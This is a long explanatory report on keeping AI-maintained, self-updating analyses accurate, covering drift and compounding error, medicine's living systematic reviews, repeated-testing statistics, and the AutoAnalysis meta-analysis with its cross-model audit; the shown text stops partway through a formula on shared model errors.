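# Keeping AI-Maintained Strategic Analyses Honest as They Update Themselves

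## What a self-updating analysis is and how it can go wrong

A strategic analysis is a document that weighs evidence and forecasts to advise on a decision. Examples include a defence ministry's threat assessment and a think tank's paper on whether a country should subsidise chip factories. Analysts have usually published such documents once and replaced them a year or more later. A self-updating analysis is one that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, revises on a schedule or when new evidence arrives, while people check some or none of the work. An update cycle is one round of finding new evidence, judging it, revising the text and publishing the new version.

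Chen and Bao (2026), in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, put the idea in a formula. An ordinary research system produces a report from a question and from whatever information it can find that day. A self-updating system has a third input, its own previous report:

R(t) = F(q, R(t−1), I(t))

Here q is the question, I(t) is the information available at time t, and F is the research process. The middle term, the previous version of the analysis, saves work and keeps the document recognisable from one version to the next. It also means that a mistake in version 3 becomes an input to version 4.

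### Why people want documents that update themselves

The consulting firm BCG says that gathering information for a strategy takes so long that most companies do it once a year, and conditions may change before the central team finishes. BCG proposes "always-on strategy", in which AI tools keep information about the market current. Its examples are SignalAI, which monitors competitors' filings and the news around the clock, and L'Oréal's TrendSpotter, which analyses more than 3,500 online sources to predict beauty trends. Both tools give strategists information but don't update the strategy document. BCG also warns that overhauling a strategy every week would confuse employees, customers and investors.

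Medicine has the same problem. According to *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026), a survey of tools for continually updated reviews, more than a year often passes between the search for studies and the publication of the results, and researchers update few reviews after that. *Updating Systematic Literature Reviews and Reports Using a Generative AI-Enabled Framework* describes one remedy, in which a health-economics team used AI agents, under human oversight, to revise the relevant sections of a review and report from 2024.

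Intelligence analysts disagree about how far to move toward continuous updating. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the US intelligence agencies risk obsolescence if they do not change how they work. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners for The Cipher Brief, proposes dropping the fixed publication date altogether and compares the analyst's job to a trading desk, where people revalue their positions all day. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, however, Edmondson of the US Office of Naval Intelligence cautions that platforms that reward speed make restraint harder to sustain, and that the harm rarely shows up as an immediate error.

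Smaller projects already run update cycles. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, used to keep notes on long-running stories by hand. He fell behind as the stories multiplied, and now has AI write and update the notes as a wiki. Policai, a tracker of Australian AI policy, checks its sources daily, weekly or monthly and has a second AI agent verify what it finds. Longterm Wiki, which covers AI risk and the organisations that work on it, prices a light automated revision of one page at $2–3 and a deep one at $10–15.

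None of these is a strategy document in the full sense. No government, company or think tank seems to have published a strategy document that a language model maintains, with a public record of its revisions. If such documents exist, they are internal. The nearest evidence comes from medical reviews, forecasts, an encyclopedia and experiments on repeated editing. It applies to strategy work only as far as that work resembles these cases.

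### One update cycle, step by step

**Search.** The system looks for new material and rechecks the old. Chen and Bao's system stores the address, title, full text and date of every source it has used. At each update it fetches the pages again and compares them, character by character, with the stored copies. A language model examines which claims have changed only if the similarity falls below 0.9. Reusing old evidence helped to cut searches from about 45 to 18 per report in one test. But if a statistics office corrects a single figure in a long release, far less than a tenth of the characters change, so the language model would not examine the correction.

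**Selection.** Most new documents do not matter to the analysis. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) gives the example of a wiki on 50 stocks that an analyst compiles on a Friday evening. By Monday, a chief executive may have left or an antitrust investigation may have begun, and the system has to find that news among hundreds of other documents on a limited budget. The paper proposes scoring each document from 0 to 1 for how much it matters to each company.

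The scores that software gives news items can be badly wrong. The log in Longterm Wiki's *Auto-Update News* lists 200 items from nine runs, and the software routed 40 of the items to a page. In March 2026 it gave OpenAI's founding announcement, from December 2015, a score of 95 on three days. It also gave a 2016 post on safety problems a score of 95 twice, routing it to a page on 15 March but not on 17 March. A newsletter from 13 March 2026, which reported that Anthropic had removed a core safety commitment, scored 92 and then 90, but the software didn't route it to a page either time. The log records routing but not edits, so the old posts may have done no harm, and the missed newsletter is more worrying.

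**Extraction.** The system must then extract the relevant facts from the chosen documents. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) breaks each source into claims, or short factual statements that make sense on their own. A language model compares each claim with those already in the document. It drops claims the document already covers, flags claims that contradict it, and assigns relevant new ones to a section.

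In Chen and Bao's scheme, the model keeps, revises or extends a section. Martin and Van Durme use a distinction from logic between learning more about an unchanged world and learning that the world has changed. The two cases call for different edits. A newly discovered estimate for 2024 belongs beside the existing one for that year, while a figure for 2026 should replace the old figure wherever the text describes the present.

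The last step is **publication**, ideally with an account of what changed. Martin and Van Durme's system logs the claims it proposes to add separately from the resulting changes in wording, so that an editor can judge the facts apart from the prose. But they tested it without an editor and withheld every contradictory claim from the text. Nobody knows yet whether the log makes human review faster or more accurate. Publication tools are scarce in medicine too. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* covers 34 tools and found only one AI tool in use for publishing updates.

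Chen and Bao simulated annual updates from 2016 to 2025, and the updated reports scored slightly higher on average than reports written afresh each year (49.2 points against 48.8 with open-source models). But a language model scored the reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and adherence to instructions, and a fluent report with wrong numbers could do well on all four.

Martin and Van Durme checked claims against sources. In their first reports, 90–96% of claims had support, and after a single update with their claim-based method, 73–84% did. When they instead gave the model the raw sources and asked it to rewrite the report, 62–69% did. The comparison is a little unfair to the updated reports, which were more than four times as long and had to represent more sources accurately. In reports written again from scratch, 86–88% of claims had support, but these reports picked up only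 about a quarter of the new facts, while the claim-based method picked up more than half.

### Drift, compounding error and provenance

Suppose a ministry keeps a paper on whether to stockpile large power transformers. The paper and its figures are invented. The first version contains this sentence: "In a 2025 survey of four manufacturers, delivery took 18 to 24 months."

Drift is a change in a document's content that no new evidence justifies. In the ministry's paper, one update shortens the sentence to "delivery can take two years", and another tidies it into "delivery takes two years". Neither edit looks like a mistake to someone who compares only the latest two versions.

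A compounding error is an error that later updates build on. Suppose an update mistakenly changes the delivery time for a transformer from 24 months to 42. The next update uses the 42 months to calculate how many spare transformers the country needs, and the one after that uses the number of spares to calculate a budget. If someone then corrects only the delivery time, the budget is still wrong, and nothing near it shows why.

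Provenance is the record that links a claim to its sources and to every change made to it. For the delivery time, it would show that the figure came from page 12 of the survey and entered the paper in March, and that an update in June changed it without citing anything new. With that record, an editor can find the bad edit in minutes and trace the budget back to it.

The Cipher Brief's practitioners want every item of evidence recorded with its source, the system action that surfaced it and the analysts' decisions about it. They also want each judgment preserved as the analyst first made it, because otherwise nobody can score it fairly once the outcome is known. *We need Git for AI Timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes something similar for forecasts of AI progress. Each forecaster would have a public file, with a written reason for every change.

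Keeping old mistakes visible lets readers see how an earlier number went wrong and how far to trust the current one. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a wiki that contains two inflated claims of covering all 20 of 20 questions. An audit found that only 14 and 12 of the answers were based on evidence, and a later repair raised both counts to 18. The wiki still shows the original claims alongside the audit and the repair.

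### Four faults that need different checks

| Fault | What happens to the delivery claim | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error of fact | "18 to 24 months" becomes "18 to 42 months" | Comparing the number with the survey |
| Lost qualifier | "In a 2025 survey of four manufacturers" disappears, so the range seems to cover the whole industry | Comparing the scope of the sentence with the survey, since the number itself is still right |
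| Lost source | The range stays, but its citation is gone or leads to a page without it | Following the citation |
| Missed update | A 2026 survey finds 30 months, and the paper keeps the old range | Searching for newer evidence |

A missed update is the hardest to catch by reading. The sentence has not changed, its citation works, and it matches its source perfectly.

It may also be the most common. *EvoWiki* (2026) presents a system that maintains a wiki from the records of successive meetings, and sorts 212 of the system's errors by cause. In 27%, the system had left out a fact during extraction, in 15% it had failed to overwrite an old value, and in 13% it had answered from an outdated one. Under 9% were facts the system made up in its answers. Meeting notes are very different from policy papers, but a reviewer who checked only for made-up facts would have missed most of these errors.

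### The arithmetic of damage and repair

Small risks add up over many updates. If each claim has a 1% chance of being damaged per update and damage is never repaired, the chance that a claim is intact after n updates is 0.99 to the power n. After 52 weekly updates that is about 59%, so a paper with 200 claims would have roughly 119 intact and 81 damaged. With monthly updates and the same risk per update, 89% would be intact after a year.

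Frequent updates therefore have a drawback, and they do not always help much. Chen and Bao found that an update after one month scored no better, relative to a report written from scratch, than an update after one year.

Now add repair. Let each damaged claim have a 5% chance per update that the system notices and fixes it. If d is the damaged share, p the chance of damage and r the chance of repair, then after the next update the damaged share is

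d × (1 − r) + (1 − d) × p

The share stops changing when new damage equals repair, which happens at d = p / (p + r). With these numbers, that is 0.01 / 0.06, or about 17%. A document that starts clean gets halfway to that level in 11 updates and reaches 16% within the year. Either halving the damage rate or doubling the repair rate lowers the final level to about 9%.

In the 200-claim paper, 17% means 33 damaged claims. Every week the system would fix one or two and damage one or two others, so the error count would stay steady and wouldn't show that the errors themselves were changing. A recommendation is more likely to be unsound than a single claim because it depends on several claims. If it depends on ten, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 16%.

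The 1% and 5% rates are illustrative. The model assumes that errors are independent and that every claim has the same risk of error, and neither is true of real systems. It also leaves out missed updates, which make a document out of date even when nobody edits it.

The risk depends heavily on the kind of edit. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked five research agents to revise their own reports and measured the share of previously covered points that were then covered less well or not at all. The agents damaged 24–39% of those points when asked to add or correct content, 14–28% when asked for formatting changes that should have left the content alone, and 9–21% when simply told to reflect and revise. Newer agents may do better than these 2025 ones, but the rates are far above 1%. Martin and Van Durme's method, which rewrites only the sections that receive new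 claims, left 96–97% of the existing text untouched. Under such a method, claims in sections that are often updated still face considerable risk, but claims in sections that rarely change face almost none.

One error can also cause others. The wrong delivery time in the ministry's paper led to a wrong stockpile figure and then a wrong budget.

Repair is just as uneven. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki with an "Error Book", which records recurring mistakes, turns them into rules for future updates and repairs the affected pages. Ordinary code finds structural errors, but a language model has to check pages against their sources to find unsupported facts, and against each other to find contradictions. If a claim has lost its source, the model can't check it against that source. The repair rate for such claims may be close to zero, and at 1% damage per week about 41% of them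 would be wrong by the end of the year.

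## Living systematic reviews in medicine

Medicine's main defence against missed updates is the living systematic review. For an ordinary systematic review, researchers gather every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, using a method fixed in advance. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results into one estimate. For a living review, researchers keep searching after publication and promptly add new studies. People still do most of the work, so these reviews show how well update cycles run before language models do the writing.

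*Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014) proposed living reviews because research was reaching doctors late. It cited an analysis of studies on brain and spinal injuries, in which the median time between a study's publication and its inclusion in a review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. Reviews also became outdated after publication. Two years on, 23% of those that had not been updated lacked evidence that would have substantively changed their conclusions.

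Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, published five pilot living reviews in 2017 and 2018. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six teams, three of them from Cochrane. The teams had three to 300 new search results to screen each month, and the work took them from five minutes to 32 hours. They were enthusiastic, but only one team formally republished its review during the pilot, partly because some had agreed to republish only if new evidence changed their conclusions.

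The COVID-19 pandemic brought many more living reviews. In *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) counted 97 on COVID-19 by November 2022. Some countries also ran living guidelines, which are treatment recommendations that a panel revises as the evidence changes. Australia's panel updated its COVID-19 guidelines weekly. *The living guidelines handbook*, which sets out methods for producing them, is itself a living document with a version number, a changelog and labels on new and updated sections.

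### Deciding in advance when to update

Cochrane (2019) recommends a living review only if the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence leaves the answer uncertain, and new studies are likely to change it. The review team then publishes a protocol specifying how often they will search, when they will add new evidence to the review, when they will reconsider their methods and when they will stop.

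Authors search the main databases every month and use a "What's New" note to tell readers whether the review is up to date or an update is pending. They republish the review less often, either on a fixed schedule, such as every four months, or whenever new evidence is likely to change the conclusions. Such evidence might reverse the direction of an effect, reveal a previously unreported serious side effect, or change the rating on GRADE, the standard scale for how certain a body of evidence is. Nobody has established how much a numerical result must change to justify a new version.

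Cochrane prefers the second option where the volume of new evidence allows it, since it spares authors and editors from republishing a review whose findings have not changed. But it is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed schedule, where anyone can see a missed date. If a review has not changed for 18 months, a reader can't tell whether the authors found nothing important or stopped looking.

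### What PRISMA-LSR requires

PRISMA 2020 is a 27-item checklist of what a systematic review should report. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) added four items and 29 smaller elements for living reviews. The team first consulted a panel of 67 people that included reviewers, guideline developers and journal editors.

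| New item | What authors report in each version | Example from a published review |
|---|---|---|
| L1: living mode parameters | How often they search each source and repeat the later steps, and when they plan to stop (or that they have no such plan) | Daily searches, weekly results online, and a full new version at least every six months |
| L2: changes to the methods | What changed since the last version, why, and whether the change also applies to studies already in the review | The authors stopped searching Chinese databases, which had added nothing that altered the evidence |
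| L3: changes to the results | Which studies entered or left, and any other change that matters | The authors removed an ivermectin trial after its retraction |
| L4: authors | Who did what in each version | A list of every change to the team since the protocol |

If nothing has changed in the methods or results, the authors have to say so, which saves returning readers from rereading those parts. They also give a version number and put the word "living" in the title, where it is easy to see. Cochrane's 2019 guidance kept the word out of the title because a review may later leave living mode, and the label would then be wrong until someone removed it.

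Akl and colleagues also recommend a dated status notice between versions. It shows whether the review is ongoing or retired, the date of the last search, and which eligible studies have been found but not yet included. This may be the most useful part of the standard for a reader who has to act today.

The standard protects less well against drift, because authors need to compare each version only with the previous one. Akl and colleagues thought adding a cumulative comparison would burden authors and readers.

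Current practice also falls short of the rule on methods. Akl and colleagues looked for a published review that said whether it had applied a new method to its old studies, and found none. This matters more once software makes the judgments. If a review switches to a new language model at version 6, the studies assessed for versions 1 to 5 still carry the old model's judgments, and the review mixes two standards. PRISMA-LSR leaves AI out because AI is not specific to living reviews and separate guidance covers its responsible use. But one of its examples already treats AI as a change of method, with a team reporting that it had used AI to sort search results from 25 May 2020 onwards.

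### The statistics of looking repeatedly

Repeatedly updating a review creates a statistical problem even if every update is accurate. If a drug does nothing, a significance test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding an effect. Rerunning the test whenever a new trial appears raises the chance that at least one test will find a false effect.

Each repeat of such a test raises the probability of at least one false alarm. When each update adds the same amount of data, that probability is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. If the tests were independent, it would grow faster, reaching 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) after five. It grows more slowly here because each analysis includes all the earlier data.

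Only a new analysis of new data counts as a look, so monthly searches do no harm in themselves. But automation makes the analysis easy to repeat, so a self-updating meta-analysis such as AutoAnalysis can involve far more looks than one that a human team updates.

Trial sequential analysis tries to keep the overall risk at 5%. It adapts a method that statisticians use when they check the results of a single trial before it has finished. The reviewers first calculate how many patients one large trial would need to detect the smallest effect worth knowing about. Suppose 20% of patients die without the drug, and a fall to 15% would matter. For a 90% chance of detecting that fall, the number of patients is

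2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 2,400

The first bracket comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 90% chance of detection. The second measures how much deaths vary by chance in the two groups. Trials in a meta-analysis also differ from one another, so the reviewers raise the total. If those differences account for half of the variance in the pooled estimate, the total doubles to 4,800 patients.

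The reviewers then divide the 5% risk among the looks, allowing very little of it early on. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming rule, with four evenly spaced looks, the p-value must fall below about 0.000015 at the first look, 0.003 at the second, 0.018 at the third and 0.044 at the last. A p-value of 0.03 with half the patients included would pass an ordinary test but miss the 0.003 threshold. Many analyses add a second boundary for concluding that a worthwhile effect is unlikely.

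Statisticians disagree about whether living reviews need to correct for repeated testing. Elliott and colleagues warned that uncorrected repeated testing produces false positives, but they also called the sequential methods controversial. These methods test whether an effect exists, while doctors mostly need to know how large it is. An estimate that people publicize because it has just crossed the threshold for significance is also likely to be too high. Elliott and colleagues offered Bayesian analysis as an alternative, which starts from a stated prior belief about the effect. The prior makes extreme estimates less extreme while there is little data, but the answer depends partly on which prior is chosen.

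Reviewers do not control trials, but their reviews can affect whether more trials are run. The people who monitor a trial look at the data to decide whether to stop it, whereas a reviewer who sees a p-value of 0.04 stops nothing, and the next version of the review will include whatever the next trial finds. But a guideline panel may recommend a drug after the first significant result, and funders may then refuse to pay for another trial.

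There is no settled practice on whether living reviews should use special statistical methods for repeated analyses. *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*, a review protocol from July 2026, plans searches every six months and will rerun its analyses when new evidence appears, but includes no such method. Akl and colleagues ask authors to report these methods if they use them but do not require their use.

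The case for correcting for repeated testing is strongest when a review can end. A team that stops updating as soon as the evidence looks conclusive has a stopping rule, as a trial does. If the result that ended the review was a false positive, it remains the review's published conclusion.

### How many reviews stayed current

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19 in June 2023. The review teams had never updated 13 of them, had updated eight once, and had updated four more than once. The teams behind six reviews had promised updates at fixed intervals of four to six months, and one of those teams kept to its schedule.

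De Silva and colleagues looked for trials missing from 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still in living mode, by comparing them with the Australian guideline team's list of trials. The reviews had dealt with 118 of the relevant trials but lacked another 119 that were possibly eligible and had more than 36,000 participants between them.

Authors told the interviewers that their conclusions still held. They may have been right, since a tenth trial of an ineffective drug rarely changes the conclusion. But readers could check this for only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode, because the others did not show studies found after publication. De Silva and colleagues use the term "zombie" for a review that is living in name only.

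Ordinary reviews are updated less often than the COVID-19 living reviews were. According to *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, authors updated 37% of 8,141 ordinary reviews of treatments and other interventions at least once, and the median time to an update was nearly five years. Authors updated 48% of the COVID-19 living reviews within about three years. But the pandemic produced trials at an unusual rate, and the other surveys of living reviews that De Silva and colleagues cite found lower shares of 38% across all medical topics and about a quarter in a larger set of COVID-19 reviews.

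Many teams seem to have kept pace for a while and then stopped. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) found that the median ratio of actual to planned update interval was 1.12, so a typical team took only 12% longer than planned between updates. But among 19 reviews with a planned interval and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times that interval without a new version.

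The Cochrane authors blamed lost funding, fading commitment, the labour of screening and slow editing. The publication dates support the point about editing. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions that teams submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. Across all versions, the median time from search to publication was 152 days. A language model that drafted an update in an hour would have removed little of that delay unless Cochrane had also reduced its editorial checks.

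Automated updating can fail less visibly than updating by a human team. When a team runs out of money, the date on the latest version shows that updates have stopped, but a faulty search program can keep putting today's date on a review while missing studies. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* is a living review that once relied on its own software for daily updates. As the software aged, its automated search of PubMed, the main medical database, began to return different results from a manual search, so the team stopped using the software.

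### When to stop

Akl and colleagues list four reasons to retire a living review: the evidence has become conclusive, the topic matters less to decision-makers, no new studies are likely, or the resources have run out. The interviews with Cochrane authors suggest another reason. One team reviewing diagnostic tests gave up because poor studies were multiplying faster than good ones, and each update took work without improving what the team could tell people.

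Few reviews plan for any of this. Six of the 25 Cochrane reviews gave criteria for leaving living mode, and *The life and death of living systematic reviews* found no retirement notice in any review it examined. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* is an exception. It promised monthly updates for a year, to April 2026, and listed in advance the conditions for then retiring the review, one of which was a year without any new eligible study.

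An outsider can also apply a rule to decide whether a review is still living, without its authors' help. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, the protocol for a continuing survey, treats a review as no longer living once its authors have not updated it for three times their planned interval. A website could apply the same rule automatically and change the review's label. In 2016 Cochrane proposed labels such as "Up to date" and "Update pending" for its reviews, but never introduced them.

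The journal article format adds to the difficulty because every substantial change needs a new publication. *Annals of Internal Medicine* handled this during the pandemic by publishing short alerts when the conclusions stood and full updates when they changed. In webinar slides, Lasserson (2026) asked whether publishing is compatible with accumulating evidence at all, and raised the possibility of turning the Cochrane Library into a living repository.

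### What AI tools had done by 2025

*The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* covers 24 studies, from a search that ended in April 2025. It classes 12 of its 34 tools as AI that works without human intervention and 22 as semi-automated, with people making or checking the key decisions. Eighteen tools helped find and screen studies, 20 helped extract data or judge the risk of bias, and ten helped with analysis. The review found only one tool for publishing updates, RobotReviewer LIVE, which also covered all these phases.

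Only ten of the 24 studies measured any effect of the tools, and only for screening and data extraction. Recall, the share of relevant studies that a tool finds, averaged 96% in the nine studies that reported it, a simple average across different tools and topics. A tool with that recall misses one relevant study in 25, and the review will omit that study unless a later search or a person finds it.

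Precision, the share of selected records that are relevant, ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, people have to discard 499 of every 500 records the tool selects. That is tedious but fairly safe, because a person can discard an irrelevant study but can't assess one the tool has left out. Two studies measured time saved, and one found that screening an abstract took 46% less time.

None of these measurements shows whether AI helped a living review stay current, reach sound conclusions or avoid carrying errors from one version to the next. Few of the tools were large language models, and those named, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. The survey excluded reviews that did not document their use of AI, so it can't show how common undisclosed use is.

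### What carries over to strategy papers

A strategy paper can adopt most of the procedure. The first version of the invented ministry paper on stockpiling power transformers could commit the analysts to a monthly search, and to a new version if delivery times changed by more than six months or a large supplier left the market. The ministry could retire the paper once it had signed the purchase contract. Between versions, a dated notice would list evidence that the analysts had found but not yet assessed. This would also address BCG's concern about confusing people with constant changes of strategy, because the advice would change only when one of those conditions was met, even though monitoring was continuous.

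Triggers carry a risk in strategy that they do not carry in medicine, because the parties being analysed can learn the triggers and exploit them. A supplier that knew the ministry would buy once delivery times passed a certain point could quote longer times. Some triggers would therefore have to stay confidential, with an auditor holding a dated copy.

Completeness is also harder to check in strategic analysis than in medicine. Public registers list many clinical trials before their results come out, which helps reviewers know what they are missing. No such register exists for evidence on a rival's intentions or a supplier's capacity. De Silva and colleagues could count 119 missing trials only because another team kept a good list. A ministry could copy that arrangement by having a second group log relevant evidence independently.

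Pooling does not transfer to strategic analyses that lack comparable studies. Ten trials of a drug may measure the same outcome in similar patients, whereas the transformer paper might rest on one survey, a company's accounts and an official's speech. These sources cannot be averaged, and there is no required number of patients to calculate, so trial sequential analysis cannot be used.

Checking repeatedly still raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the ministry's analysts check transformer prices monthly and recommend buying when the price rise exceeds a threshold that chance alone would exceed in 5% of months. If the months are independent, the analysts have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two such months in a row cuts that to under 3% but delays the recommendation by a month. Actual prices move in trends, which makes consecutive months above the threshold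 more common, so the analysts would have to base the rule on the price history.

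## AutoAnalysis, a meta-analysis that updates itself

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system that finds experiments in which people work with generative AI, extracts the results, pools them and repeats the cycle on a schedule. Language models do nearly all of the work, unlike in medicine's living reviews. The aim is to find out when people and AI do better together and when one of them does better alone, which a company would want to know before reorganising its work around AI.

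The same researchers had earlier answered a similar question by hand. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) started from 5,126 papers and used 370 effect sizes from 74 of them. An effect size is a standardised measure of how large a difference an experiment found. AutoAnalysis used 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in its run of 26 October 2026. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) presents another system of this kind.

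### From 1,759 records to 420 papers

In June 2026 the researchers searched abstracts in the ACM Digital Library and the Web of Science. They added the studies covered by twelve recent reviews, on subjects from programming assistants to medical diagnosis. This gave them 1,759 records.

Since then, the system has found papers through citations. At the start of each update cycle, a search agent takes every paper that has passed full-text review and uses OpenAlex, an open index of research, to find the works it cites and the works that cite it. By the October run, the collection had grown to 15,495 records.

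OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cleans these records, checking details such as the title, the date and whether the paper went through peer review. It then screens the titles and abstracts, and it passed 2,403 papers, or about 16%. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, looks for a copy of each remaining paper, decides whether the experiment qualifies and extracts the numbers. It included 420 papers. Some of the other 1,983 may have been eligible, because the model can't judge a paper it can't find.

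All the agents read from and write to one master table, which tracks provenance at the level of the paper. Each candidate paper has a row that records where it came from, when it was added, why the models accepted or rejected it at screening and at full-text review, and whether they extracted its results. If a well-known experiment is missing from the results, the table shows whether the search never found it, the screening model rejected it, or the extraction failed, and each of these needs a different fix.

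### What the two estimates mean

AutoAnalysis reports its results as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a correction for small samples, approximately 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1) for groups of n₁ and n₂ people. Suppose 20 people using AI average 75 points on a test, 20 people without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is half a standard deviation, J is 0.98, and g is 0.49. Because g has no units, a meta-analysis can average results from a writing test and a diagnosis test.

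Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 70% of people working alone, but only about 36% of scores from the better of human or AI alone.

Both results can be true at once. If doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly, an AI system 85%, and doctors using the system 80%, the system raises the doctors' accuracy by ten percentage points but is more accurate without them.

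The negative estimate draws on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, far fewer than the 451 experiments behind the positive estimate, because it includes only experiments that also tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the negative estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remained statistically significant. Removing 49 outliers from the comparison with humans alone lowered that estimate only from 0.53 to 0.45. We can therefore be more confident that AI helps people than about how much worse the combination does than the better of the two alone.

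Even in the comparison with humans alone, smaller experiments reported larger gains. This is a warning sign because the pattern can arise when journals don't publish small studies with disappointing results. But a second method, which estimates how many studies are missing from the collection, estimated that none were.

A system that copies numbers accurately also can't fix a bad experiment. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, of research on AI in education. O'Neill examined 14 of the 39 meta-analyses and found impossible statistics and invented references. One underlying study compared nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI against students who had no study sessions.

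Four of the twelve reviews that supplied AutoAnalysis's first records cover education. These four may not be among the 14 reviews that O'Neill audited, and AutoAnalysis applies its own criteria to each study instead of reusing the reviews' averages. But if a paper reports an impossible standard deviation and GPT-6 Astra copies it correctly, checking the record against the paper won't reveal the error.

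### What thirty papers can show

Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their study, which means they filed a plan before they had results. This makes it harder to pick the criteria that give the most striking answer. Preregistration does not catch misread papers, so they also audited the system's work.

After finalising the pipeline, the AutoAnalysis researchers checked 30 papers at each of three steps: screening, full-text review and extraction. They call this a sanity check, not a formal study of reliability, because the samples were small and they checked the papers themselves instead of using independent raters.

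They also built an audit agent on Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, so that the auditor would belong to a different model family than the GPT models it checks. The agent drew its own random samples of 30 papers.

| Step | Result of the machine audit | Nature of the disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 90% agreement | Borderline cases of eligibility |
| Full-text review | 83% agreement | The auditor could not get the full text |
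| Extraction | No wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers | None |

The 90% agreement is less impressive than it looks because most records are easy to reject. Two screeners who each passed 16% of records at random would agree about 74% of the time. At a rate of three disagreements in 30, roughly 1,550 decisions among 15,495 records would be disputed. If the auditor were right about only a tenth of those, about 155 decisions would be wrong.

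All five disagreements behind the 83% figure concerned papers that the auditor couldn't read, so they reflect access to journals more than the quality of the decisions.

Many papers could still contain extraction errors even though the audit found none in its sample of 30, which seems the most reassuring result. If a share p of all papers contains an error, the chance of drawing 30 papers without one is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the audit is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 9.5%, or about 40 papers in a collection of 420.

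Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a good approximation of the limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this method in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened. An auditor would need about 300 papers without an error to bring the limit down to 1%.

The limit of 40 papers is the worst case that fits the sample, and the true number may be zero. The typical paper contributed between four and five effect sizes, so the auditor probably checked about 140 effect sizes. If errors in effect sizes were independent of each other, the limit would be about 2% of effect sizes. But a model that misreads a table is likely to get several numbers from it wrong, so it is safer to count papers.

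All of this assumes the auditor notices every error it meets. If it notices only half, the limit doubles to about 19%, or 80 papers. The researchers could measure how many errors it notices by planting known ones. Without such a test, a clean result could mean either that the extraction was accurate or that the auditor missed errors.

Cost is hardly a reason to audit only 30 papers by machine. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 extract 48 items from each of eight surgical studies for a total of $1.97. Newer models can cost more. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. At those prices, the same volume of text would cost about 85 cents per paper, or roughly $355 for all 420.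 Vaccaro and colleagues plan to expand the audit. A machine could check every paper, while people, whose time is expensive, could check the random samples.

People might start with the eight outlying experiments, since a misread number can make an experiment an outlier. People often mistake a standard error for a standard deviation. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of a group's average is a fifth of the standard deviation, so this mistake would turn an effect of 0.5 into one of 2.5.

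The audit's clean result also covers only three kinds of number. An effect can come out backwards even when all three are right, for instance when a model treats a longer completion time as a better score. AutoAnalysis also sorts experiments by the type of task, the AI involved and the way people worked with it, which takes more judgement than copying a mean. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, discusses a test in which eight language models extracted hundreds of variables from thousands of studies. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable, so a good result for sample sizes is weak evidence that a model classifies tasks well.

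### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

The audit agent is useful only when it disagrees with a wrong decision. If both models make the same mistake, the audit records an agreement.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

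p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

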